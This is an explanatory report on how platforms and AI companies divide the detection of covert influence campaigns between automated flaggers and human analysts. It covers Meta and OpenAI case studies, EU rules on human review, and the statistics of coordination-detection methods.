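# Dividing the Work Between AI Flaggers and Human Analysts in Detecting Coordinated Campaigns

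## What a coordinated campaign is and what has to be decided about it

A coordinated campaign is a group of accounts working together towards a shared goal. Many campaigns are ordinary, such as a boycott, a charity appeal or a fan club promoting a new single. Others conceal who runs them, and when their aim is political, researchers and companies call them influence operations or information operations. Social media platforms, AI companies and outside investigators use both software and people to look for covert campaigns. The software, called a flagger, scans large numbers of accounts and produces flags, which mark accounts or groups as worth attention, usually with a score. An analyst then investigates the flagged account or group and decides, or advises on, what it is.

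A flag is normally based on a pattern in what accounts do, such as near-identical posts a few seconds apart. Separate questions remain about whether the people behind those accounts are lying about themselves, who employs them and whether anyone listens to them. The evidence needed to answer these questions is often in data the flagger didn't examine.

### Where the term came from

On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) said they had broken the company's ban on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB). By December the company had used the phrase in so many announcements that Gleicher (2018), who led the team enforcing the ban, recorded a video to explain what it meant and how it differed from "fake news". The rule concerns conduct, so a network can break it while posting only true statements,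 if its accounts mislead people about who is speaking.

The wording has changed several times since. Facebook's 2018 definition covered groups of Pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In October 2019 the company added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. A later version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta, Facebook's parent company, omits that condition from the current definition on its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy page, but its security page still carries the older wording. The policy page defines CIB as a "particularly sophisticated" form of inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Inauthentic behavior, the broader category, means complex deception through a network of fake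 accounts, Pages or Groups that the same person or people control.

Now that this condition has been dropped, an analyst can apply the CIB label without proving a political purpose. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher had used purpose to distinguish CIB, which was typically meant to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, from ordinary inauthentic behavior, which was meant to gain wider distribution and often money. He warned that spammers who use political themes as clickbait can look, at first glance, like a political operation. The analyst still has to decide whether the deception is "particularly sophisticated", which is a matter of degree with no obvious unit of measurement.

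Academic researchers mostly study a wider range of behavior. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) surveys 122 papers and finds that many borrow Facebook's 2018 definition, while those with their own definition tend to describe whatever their detection method measures. One group of researchers looks for a "surprising lack of independence" between users, another for exceptional similarity, and another for users who take the same action within minutes of one another. None of these criteria includes deception. The survey's own framework consists of actors, actions and intent. Most detection methods start from actions because they are usually visible, while observers have to infer intent.

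Words like "surprising" also need a baseline. Here that would be a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. Mannocci and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on one, so two competent teams can examine the same accounts and disagree about whether their behavior needs explaining.

Platforms also disagree, in their case because their rules differ. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against Hong Kong's democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit recognized the same material as low-quality and one-sided but did not treat it as a violation.

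### Coordination and deception come apart

A coordination detector picks up real people doing a similar thing at a similar time, including fans who post together openly. *The Coordination Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021) reports that the review site Yelp removed more than 1,100 reviews in 2019 after fans rushed to defend their favorite celebrities. Fans acting under their own names are not a covert network, though Yelp had grounds to remove the reviews because the writers had no first-hand experience of the businesses.

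Suppose a man runs a single account on which he poses as a nurse in a city he has never visited. He is deceiving people, and a platform may well catch him under its rules against fake accounts. But he is not coordinating with anyone, so software that compares accounts with each other has no related account to compare with his.

A covert network combines the two. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. Meta traced them to Iran. The operators ran meme accounts about American politics and tagged real journalists and politicians to propose collaborations. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

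A campaign is coordinated when its accounts act together, even if one person runs them all. Meta's rule treats one person running thirty fake profiles as a coordinated network, but not thirty sincere people who agree on a hashtag. The two cases may look much the same on a graph of who posted what and when.

Whether a campaign is harmful is a separate question from whether it is authentic. Some participants in the Arab Spring protests hid their identities to escape surveillance, which makes them inauthentic in the survey's sense but not harmful. Some hate groups organize openly. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved large numbers of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend, and left the campaign with rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on the prank as CIB, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and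 did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. In 2021 Facebook wrote a separate rule, on "coordinated social harm", for networks of mainly authentic users who organize to break its policies and cause harm.

### Five judgments

Anyone who handles a flagged group faces five questions:

1. Do these accounts act together?
2. Are they deceptive?
3. Who runs them?
4. Does it matter?
5. What should be done?

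Mannocci and colleagues formalize the early part of this work as two functions. The first, *f*, takes a set of users and a record of their actions and returns possible coordinated groups. The second, *g*, takes each group and returns information about it, such as whether it is inauthentic or harmful. So *f* addresses only the first of the five questions, and neither function covers what to do about a group.

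A case from August 2026 shows how different the evidence for each answer can be. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts in Israel. The link between the accounts was fairly clear. Their users generated posts about the same institute, and these posts then appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. One user also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, some of which shared the institute's material.

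Showing deception took a different kind of work. The users prompted in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI's investigators also read a sample of 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one article on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Meta, which began its own investigation after a tip from OpenAI, found fictitious "analysts" and "journalists" on Instagram, with AI-generated videos of them talking to the camera.

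OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, and Meta found links to people there, but neither company named an organization as running the campaign. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. A finding about who runs or directs a campaign is called attribution, and it often consists of only a country and a degree of confidence.

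The effect seemed small. Typical posts drew few views, and about 200 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages. The Telegram channels had more followers, generally 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread. Operations in that category are active on several platforms and show some signs of reaching authentic audiences. But OpenAI thought the operation mattered mainly because of its infrastructure, a credible-looking institute that the operators could have put to larger use later. That judgment is partly a forecast, so follower counts can't confirm or refute it.

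OpenAI then banned the ChatGPT accounts and published its findings, and Meta removed 24 accounts and Pages. Facebook has also used milder measures, including warnings and reduced distribution, for inauthentic behavior short of CIB.

A platform can act before it has made all five judgments. When Facebook made its July 2018 removals, it did not know who was responsible. Stamos (2018), in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?*, explained that the evidence pointed towards the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization behind much of the abuse around the 2016 US election, but was not strong enough for a firm attribution, and that enforcing the rules did not require one. Facebook's director of security, Chad Greene, wrote a few weeks later that the company had hurried the removals because of an approaching event. His general advice was to keep watching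 a campaign while the investigation is still producing new information, and to act at once when someone's safety is at risk.

Whether a campaign is deceptive is harder to leave undecided. If an analyst mistakes a crowd of sincere activists for a covert network, every later step compounds the error, and the activists lose their accounts. *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) lists the silencing of activism among the field's main ethical risks, along with false positives and opaque enforcement by platforms.

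### Who looks, and what each can see

Platform security teams see the most, because they can examine login data and other technical traces, such as the internet addresses and devices behind accounts, the phone numbers used at registration, and the currency used to pay for ads. Skilled operators know this and try to hide those traces. The Iranian accounts that posed as Americans connected only through US and Canadian proxies and hosting services, and another Iranian network in Meta's report used clean devices so that its accounts would share as little infrastructure as possible. Security teams also have this access only on their own company's services. When the same operators post on a rival platform, Meta's investigators see roughly what the public sees, unless the rival shares more.

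AI companies see campaigns being prepared. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports suggested an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. Hardly anyone could have worked out that scale from the posts alone. But the evidence for it was the operators' own account of their work, and OpenAI could match only some of the tactics to activity it found online. OpenAI also sees only part of what operators do. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, later status reports suggested that the operators had gone ahead without it.

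Universities and nonprofit investigators work from public data and can follow a campaign across platforms. Grégoire, a researcher at the nonprofit EU DisinfoLab, says the lab itself became a target after it exposed an earlier operation. Different accounts posted very similar tweets against it, some less than three seconds apart, and Twitter later removed around 600 accounts. Outside investigators generally lack login data, so they struggle to tell whether ten accounts belong to one person or to ten people working together.

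Commercial security firms do similar work, sometimes under contract to the platforms. In July 2018 the firm FireEye alerted Facebook to a network from Iran, and Facebook's investigators then found more accounts in that network.

Governments have access to evidence that none of the others can get. Law enforcement agencies can connect accounts using evidence from outside any platform, and they can punish the people responsible, while a company can only remove them from its platform. For example, the US Department of Justice tied the early infrastructure of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, to three named Russian organizations. A government may also have its own reasons for reporting a network. In a post that Facebook republished alongside the one by Stamos, Gleicher wrote that the company has to vet the source of such tips and check them against its own investigation.

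### What a flag is worth

Three quantities describe what an analyst can expect from a flag. The base rate is the share of all groups that belong to a campaign. Recall is the share of real campaigns that the software flags. Precision is the share of flagged groups that belong to a campaign.

Suppose a platform examines 1,000 groups of accounts, and 10 of them are covert campaigns, a base rate of 1%. The software flags nine of the ten, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 36 of the 990 ordinary groups, an error rate of less than 4%. The analyst receives 45 flagged groups, nine of which are campaigns. Precision is therefore 20%, meaning four in five flags are wrong, even though the software classifies most campaigns and most ordinary groups correctly.

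The value of a flag depends on the base rate. Among 1,000 groups of which 100 are campaigns, the same software would flag 90 campaigns and about 33 ordinary groups, and precision would rise to 73%. Researchers who tested it on data in which half the groups are campaigns would measure a precision of about 96%. An analyst therefore can't interpret a precision figure well without knowing what share of the tested groups were campaigns.

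Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the campaigns that everyone missed. Precision depends on what a flag is supposed to mean. If the software flags a fan club as "acting together", the flag is correct, but it becomes a false positive if the platform reads it as "covert network".

Grégoire held in 2021 that "only humans can eliminate false positives and misleads". He based this on experience of investigations rather than a measured comparison, and software has since taken on some work that then needed a person. The questions are therefore which of the five judgments people should keep and how far they should trust the flag that starts the process. Reviewers who simply follow the machine, a tendency known as automation bias, add little, but those who ignore it discard the nine real campaigns along with the 36 false alarms.

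## How platforms and AI companies divide the work today

In 2024 David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, and Lindsay Hundley, its global threat intelligence lead, gave Canadian parliamentary committees the same three-part account of how the company deals with covert campaigns. Expert investigators uncover the most sophisticated operations. Meta publishes the findings and shares technical details with other companies, researchers and governments. Its engineers also build the findings into automated detection to catch similar activity at scale.

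According to the officials, much of the knowledge passes from investigators to the software. Investigators work out how an operation behaves, and the software then looks for that behavior. Flags also start investigations, as in the usual picture of a machine flagging and a person checking.

The automated and human sides handle very different volumes. Agranovich said that Meta had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year, and Hundley said nearly two billion. Both said Meta had found over 99% of them proactively. By contrast, the company had exposed a little over 200 covert influence operations since it began reporting on them in 2017, or roughly 30 a year. The automated volume has remained high. Meta's report under the EU's disinformation code lists 692 million fake accounts for Facebook alone in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth.

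Software and human analysts often deal with different kinds of fake accounts, so these numbers shouldn't be read as a contest between them. Software often removes a fake account within minutes of its creation, before it has a persona or an audience, while an account in an influence operation may have a plausible face, a posting history and real followers. The 99% is the share of disabled accounts that Meta found before a user reported them. It doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out accounts that nobody noticed.

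### What investigators have handed over

The fullest description of how a company turns findings into software comes from Meta's work against terrorist groups. These groups break different rules from CIB networks, but their accounts also form networks that return after removal. Meta's August 2026 threat report describes one such organization, active in Syria, Iraq and other countries. Meta removed about 1,100 of its accounts and other assets in December 2024, and specialist teams removed about 4,300 more during two weeks in February 2025. Members kept coming back, so Meta built automated systems to keep acting against them between these large removals.

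One system looks for comments under popular posts in which members linked to propaganda on file-sharing sites. A large language model first analyzes each link's features, and the system blocks the links that it rates as violations with high confidence. It has detected more than 100 links across more than 10,000 comments and shares, and Meta puts its precision at 100%. This is a good result, but the number of links is small. Even if someone checked 100 links and found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Meta does not explain how it checked the links or say how many the system missed.

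For a terrorist organization in Colombia, Meta gave its language model less authority. The model picks out accounts that very probably belong to the organization, and a person makes the final decision. Older, simpler software, which experts set up with characteristic keywords, naming conventions and network markers, can act on its own, and it detected and disabled more than 350 assets in 2026. Meta does not explain why the more capable language model needs a person's approval when the simpler software does not. A likely reason is that an expert who writes a rule knows what will trigger it, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that might lead a language model to flag an account. Wrongly disabling an account is also usually a worse mistake than wrongly blocking a link.

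Image recognition mainly saves investigators time. Meta disabled roughly 450 assets linked to an ethno-nationalist group in Pakistan, most of which its image tools had found first. Meta says such tools let investigators find certain categories of terrorist content about ten times faster, though searching may not have been the slowest part of an investigation.

I would be wary of assuming the same success against influence operations.

 

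A terrorist group's accounts have to be recognizable to sympathizers, and one of Meta's systems looks for the ways they advertise membership. People running a covert campaign try to avoid leaving such signs.

Some fake accounts have almost no activity for a detector to examine. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had hardly posted or made connections. A program had apparently generated their names without regard for Hindi, and some were unpronounceable strings of one repeated consonant, like "SSSSS KKKKK" in English. The names were one of several signals, along with traces left at registration. Meta treated the accounts as stock for future scams, not as CIB. It could not tell whether the people who made the accounts also meant to use them, but it could still identify the accounts as fake.

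### Who found the networks

The nine case studies of CIB in the same report involve far fewer accounts. The table shows the total number of Facebook and Instagram accounts, Pages and Groups that Meta removed in each case.

| Origin | Main targets | Items removed | How Meta found the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain | France and seven African countries | 38 | Not stated |
| Israel | France, the UK, Australia, Iran and others | 1,263 | Meta's investigation |
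| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa and others | 48 | Not stated |
| Russia | Hungary | 10 | Meta's investigation |
| Russia (the "International Burke Institute") | France and other Western countries | 24 | Tip from OpenAI |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | The US and several European countries | 88 | Not stated |
| Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 41 | Not stated |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 118 | Not stated |
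| Iran | The US | 35 | Meta's investigation |

The Israeli network accounts for three-quarters of the 1,665 items. It was large because its operators ran clusters of automated accounts that used AI to write comments under the posts of a few main accounts. The other eight networks had 402 items between them, so a detector that looks for volume could easily miss them.

Meta credits its own investigations with three of the nine cases and OpenAI with one. Even where it names an internal investigation, Meta does not say whether the investigation began with an automated flag, an analyst's hunch or an earlier case. It does say that it identified the networks it disrupted in this period through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Some of the behavior would suit automated detection. In the Hungarian case, the operators renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just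 before launching their campaign. One cluster in the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria posted identical narratives from different accounts in quick succession. Connecting that network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria presumably took a human investigator.

Outsiders used to receive more of the credit. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organization, examined Facebook's 78 CIB removals from 2018 to 2020 and found that outside tips had helped with almost a third. It is unclear from the 2026 cases whether that share has fallen, because Meta doesn't say where the first lead came from in five of them. An outside group may also contribute without supplying the first lead. For example, the think tank GLOBSEC had already exposed a fake research institute that appears in Meta's account of a Russian campaign in Moldova.

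Tips can also bring in evidence from outside the platform. The clearest examples in Meta's report are fraud cases. In one, the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, an American organization, shared email addresses linked to scams, which led investigators to more than 2,000 accounts. Those accounts mostly used Facebook and Instagram to prepare for thefts that were to happen elsewhere.

### How Doppelganger adapted

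Automated detection also changes what operators do. By late 2024, the long-running Russian campaign Doppelganger had become a high-volume operation that made little effort to build personas or an audience. It ran image ads with short texts and no links, mainly in Germany, France and Israel, and constantly replaced its infrastructure. Meta reports that its automated systems typically blocked the ads before anyone saw them. Software is well suited to catching this kind of campaign because the operators repeat themselves and investigators already know who they are.

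In late January 2026 the daily activity stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May the operators targeted France and Germany again, but not Israel.

Meanwhile the organizations behind Doppelganger started smaller campaigns that looked different. One, which Meta links to a Russian public relations company called the Social Design Agency, used 21 accounts and Pages, posed as local news outlets and had about 1,300 followers on Facebook. ANO Dialog, an organization founded by Moscow's city government, ran a network of 51 accounts and Pages that promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. The network had an AI-generated persona for Armenians in Germany and shared genuine news articles to gain credibility. Another ANO Dialog campaign, which Meta says was coordinated with a Russian PR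 firm, combined propaganda with opinion polling. The operators asked leading questions and advertised the answers as statistics.

These campaigns require more work from investigators than the original did. A system tuned to floods of crude ads is poorly suited to detecting a handful of accounts that share real articles. Meta connected the campaigns through other evidence, including similar techniques for redirecting web links and a contractor that had worked for both Doppelganger and an ANO Dialog network. Once investigators have made such a connection, engineers can write new defenses for that campaign, but the operators can change their methods again.

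Meta attributes the split to years of defensive pressure and argues that constant adaptation lowers the quality of the operators' work. The timing is consistent with this, but the operators also had elections in Hungary and Armenia to influence, and a second organization had taken on a larger role, which could also explain the split. It is also unclear whether quality fell, since the Armenian network had about 9,600 followers on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram, while the old ads built no audience.

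### How other companies use their models

Google and TikTok publish shorter reports on their work. Google's Threat Analysis Group issues a bulletin that lists the YouTube channels it has terminated for coordinated influence operations and the country or organization it links them to. TikTok's reports on covert influence operations give each network's location, intended audience, and numbers of accounts and followers. Readers learn what the companies removed but little about how software and investigators shared the work.

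AI companies have written more about using models as tools for investigators. In its June 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI called AI "a force multiplier for our expert investigative teams". Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a case in which a commercial operation used the company's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake political personas and to decide when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

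Anthropic used classifiers, which pick out potentially harmful requests, and hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual conversations and then summarizes the summaries. This lets staff see patterns across far more text than they could read. For example, a request for a friendly comment under a politician's post looks innocent until an analyst sees a hundred similar requests, each for a different persona. However, an analyst who reads only the summaries depends on the model to have kept the relevant details.

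The companies are less specific about who decides on a ban. They generally write that "we" banned or terminated the accounts, which could mean that an investigator made the decision or that an automatic rule did. If a campaign appears in a public report, a person very likely made the decision, because somebody has worked through the evidence. The companies disclose much less about accounts that never appear in a report.

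### Fewer people reviewing ordinary content

Most human decisions on a platform concern single posts rather than networks, and companies are rapidly replacing the people who make them. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside firms for content enforcement and make wider use of AI systems built on large language models. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the new systems "consistently perform better than our current methods". People would still handle decisions such as account appeals and reports to law enforcement, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

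By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios story cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta aimed to pass 90% by the end of the year for specific content formats, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). TikTok has also moved toward automated moderation. In August 2025, when it planned to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in the UK, TikTok said that automated technology identified and took down over 85% of the content removed for breaking its rules.

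Meta employees gave the Guardian a less favorable account in November 2026. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, according to the statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

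Both accounts could be true. Average accuracy can improve while results in smaller languages get worse, and a system that makes fewer mistakes can still leave the people harmed by them with nobody to contact for help. The size of the improvement also depends on the original error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of content removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. If reviewers had the same error rate, 13% fewer mistakes would still leave nearly nine wrong removals in every hundred.

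Meta also expressed the errors as a share of everything people posted, which came to less than 0.1%. This figure looks much better because almost all of those posts were never candidates for removal. It could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the error rate was mostly steady in the following quarter, although a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

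None of these figures measures errors in CIB removals. Such errors could be rarer, since investigators spend more time on each case, but a single mistake can affect many accounts at once. In late 2025, Meta revised its rules partly so that authentic communities, Pages and Groups could stay online when a covert operation had targeted, managed or co-opted them. To apply that rule, someone has to distinguish the operators from the people they deceived, even when both belong to the same cluster.

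Replacing reviewers also affects how well a company can measure its own mistakes. Meta estimates how much violating content remains on its services from samples that reviewers label, and some of its estimates rose in 2025 largely because it had changed reviewers' training and procedures. Meta has since begun using AI for this measurement too. If the models that remove content and the models that label the samples miss the same violations, the estimates will be too low.

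### Where the law requires a person

European law requires human involvement at certain points, mostly after a platform has acted. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users the right to complain to a platform that removes their content or suspends their account. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The original removal or suspension can be fully automatic, so an activist whom software mistakes for part of a covert network may lose their account and can count on human involvement only after complaining. "Supervision" is also a fairly loose standard, and the article does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or what evidence they must see.

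Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers some first decisions as well. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorize. Losing a social media account may be significant enough, depending on what the person used it for. A journalist or shopkeeper has a stronger argument than someone who rarely posts.

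A company doesn't necessarily escape the rule by having an employee act on the machine's output. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency made an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court did not consider platforms, but by analogy, a coordination score that analysts almost always follow might count as the decision.

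The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the person should be able to do. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to disregard or override the system's output. But content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a platform's flagger will usually fall outside the article. Some systems that police use to assess evidence or profile suspects are on the list. These duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

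The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such duties do what lawmakers expect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring it anyway can make things worse, because a reviewer's presence makes a flawed system seem acceptable. When the system fails, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of catching the error, rather than the people who chose the system.

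Green's remedy would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and decide whether to approve the system. Green objects to treating human involvement as a safeguard when nobody has tested whether people catch mistakes, but he does not want to remove people from these decisions.

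He was writing about governments, and voters don't approve Meta's software, but the demand for evidence applies more easily to platforms. A platform could insert known errors among the flags it sends to analysts and publish how many they catch, broken down by language and type of case. Meta's precision figures don't show how many errors analysts catch, because they combine the mistakes that a person approved with those that no person saw. Running such a test before every new rule would be impractical, since Doppelganger's operators changed targets within weeks. A platform could instead test each type of decision, such as blocking a link or disabling an account, and repeat the test when it changes the software or the reviewers' workload.

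## How a coordination flag is computed and what it establishes

Most published coordination detectors work the same way. A researcher guesses what behavior might reveal a campaign's accounts, such as reposting the same messages within seconds of each other, and software then searches for groups of accounts that do this unusually often. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method. It assumes that authentic users act more or less independently, so unexpected similarity between accounts is evidence of coordination.

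### A toy case with five accounts

The researcher first chooses a type of action to compare across accounts, such as sharing an article, using a hashtag or reposting a message. The software links any two accounts that took this action on the same object within a set time of each other. In the simplest version, the weight of a link is the number of times this happened. The software then removes the weak links and extracts the groups that remain connected. In the resulting coordination network, two accounts can be linked even if they have never followed or replied to each other.

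Suppose five accounts share four news articles in one day, at these times:

| Article | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00:05 | 9:00:20 | 9:00:41 | 9:40:00 | – |
| 2 | 13:15:02 | 13:15:30 | 13:15:48 | 16:10:00 | – |
| 3 | 18:30:10 | 18:30:25 | – | 18:30:50 | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | 21:05:00 | 21:05:40 |

With a time limit of one minute, the tie between A and B has a weight of 3, and C has a tie of weight 2 to each. D has ties of weight 1 to A, B and E, so all five accounts are connected. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) drops every tie of weight 1, because two people can easily share one thing by chance. Applying the same rule here removes D and E and leaves A, B and C as the flagged group.

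If the researcher raises the limit to one day, D has ties of weight 3 to A and B and of weight 2 to C, and joins the group. The network would look the same whether D was a slow member of a ring or somebody who reads the same newspaper as the others. It would also look the same if A, B and C were three strangers whose phones show the same news alerts.

In working versions of the method, Pacheco and colleagues give less weight to popular posts, because thousands of people can repost a celebrity without coordinating. They also leave out accounts with too little activity to compare. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organization in Syria, they required at least ten retweets per account and kept only the strongest 0.5% of ties. A cutoff like this reduces false positives, but it would still keep the strongest 0.5% of ties in a dataset with no campaign.

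For this reason, Pacheco and colleagues recommend that someone inspect the groups by hand. In one day of tweets from before the 2018 US midterm elections, their largest group was 404 accounts that had posted identical sequences of hashtags. The software had correctly detected coordination, but a person had to find out that the tweets came from an app called "Backfire Trump", which posted calls for stricter gun laws on its users' behalf.

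The choice of action depends on the platform. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar et al., 2025) applied the method to 793,000 videos about the 2024 US election. It found suspicious groups through synchronized posting and identical hashtag sequences, but not through similar speech or the use of TikTok's tools for combining one's video with someone else's, probably because ordinary users copy and remix each other all the time.

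The time limit matters just as much. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested seven limits, from ten seconds to one day, on reposts in 14 known campaigns. Even with short windows, groups made up mostly of campaign accounts appeared in over 80% of windows for an operation from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but almost never for one from Armenia. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but mixed more ordinary users into the groups. Precision was often very high for short windows, but it counted only windows where campaign accounts were the majority of at least one group. It therefore measures how well the successful detections excluded ordinary users, and an analyst would also need to know how many flagged groups were false alarms.

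### Comparing a pair of accounts with chance

A time limit is a crude way to decide whether the timing of two posts is surprising. Two accounts that both post all day will often post within a minute of each other, while two that post once a week rarely will. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) replaces the limit with a statistical test for each pair of accounts.

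For every item that both accounts acted on, such as a post or a hashtag, the test measures the average gap between one account's action and the other's next one. It then randomly redraws the timestamps from a null model 100 times and counts the number of draws, *r*, in which the gap is at least as short as the real one. The p-value for that item is (*r* + 1)/101. Fisher's method combines the p-values of all the items the pair has in common into a single value, *p*. A small *p* means that the null model would rarely produce such close timing.

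The pair's score is

−log *p* − 1

where log is the natural logarithm. A *p* of 0.5 gives a score of about −0.3, 0.05 gives 2.0 and 0.01 gives 3.6. Subtracting 1 makes the average score zero for accounts that act independently. One shared item can contribute a score of at most about 3.6, so a pair needs repeated coincidences to score much higher. The average score among all pairs within a coordinating group is the signal strength, μ.

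All of this depends on what counts as chance, and Iannucci and colleagues compare four null models:

- The uniform-modality model spreads each action evenly over the whole period in which anyone in the data took that type of action.
- The uniform-account model spreads an account's actions evenly over the period in which that account was active.
- The account-activity model keeps the date of each action but redraws the time of day from the account's usual hours on that day of the week.
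- The item-virality model redraws the times from those at which all accounts acted on the same item.

Two nurses on night shifts who often share the same articles at four in the morning look synchronized under both uniform models, but the account-activity model allows for their hours. Two fans who repost a singer's announcement within seconds of each other still look suspicious under the account-activity model, but the item-virality model allows for the rush of reposts. None of the four models allows for both personal habits and viral posts. A flag from this test therefore establishes that accounts acted closer together in time than one particular model of chance predicts, but it doesn't rule out innocent explanations that the model leaves out.

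### When a group is detectable

The scores for all pairs of *n* accounts can be arranged in a square table with one row and one column per account. A campaign of *k* accounts forms a *k* × *k* block with higher scores on average, but its rows are scattered through the table because nobody knows which accounts belong to it. Statisticians have studied this as the planted submatrix problem, and Iannucci and colleagues adapt their results to determine how strong the signal has to be.

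Detection is impossible if μ is below the smaller of these two values:

√(2 log(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) and √2 · *n*/*k*²

It is easy if μ is at or above the smaller of these two:

√*n* / (*k* − 1) and √(2*n*(*n* − 1)) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

The first "easy" value applies to a spectral test, which looks for one dominant pattern across the whole table, and the second applies to a test that adds up all the scores. Detection is hard between the impossible and easy regimes, where an exhaustive search might find the group but the known fast tests do not.

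With *n* = 10,000 accounts and a group of *k* = 100, the two values for the lower boundary are 0.31 and 1.41. The smaller value applies, so detection is impossible below about 0.31. The two values for the upper boundary are 1.01 and 1.43, so detection is easy above about 1.01. An exhaustive search would provably succeed from about 0.43 but would have to examine more than 10²⁴¹ possible groups. Nobody has proved whether any test works between 0.31 and 0.43.

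These signals are weak in any single pair of accounts. Under the distribution that Iannucci and colleagues assume for coordinated pairs, a μ of 1.01 means that a typical pair in the group has a *p* of about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a typical independent pair. An analyst would have no reason to investigate such a pair on its own. The evidence comes from small deviations in the same direction across 4,950 pairs.

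Small groups are much harder to detect. A network of 35 accounts, the size of the Iranian one that posed as American activists and students, would be easy to detect among 10,000 accounts only if μ were above 2.9. Narrowing the search lowers the required signal, because the spectral boundary falls with the square root of *n*. An analyst with good reason to look at only 2,500 of those accounts would halve it.

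"Impossible" is a strong word for the mathematical result. Below the boundary, the false alarm rate and miss rate of any test add up to at least 0.34, while blind guessing gives a total of 1. But detection here only means establishing that a coordinated group exists somewhere in the table. Identifying its members, which a platform has to do before it can remove them, is at least as difficult.

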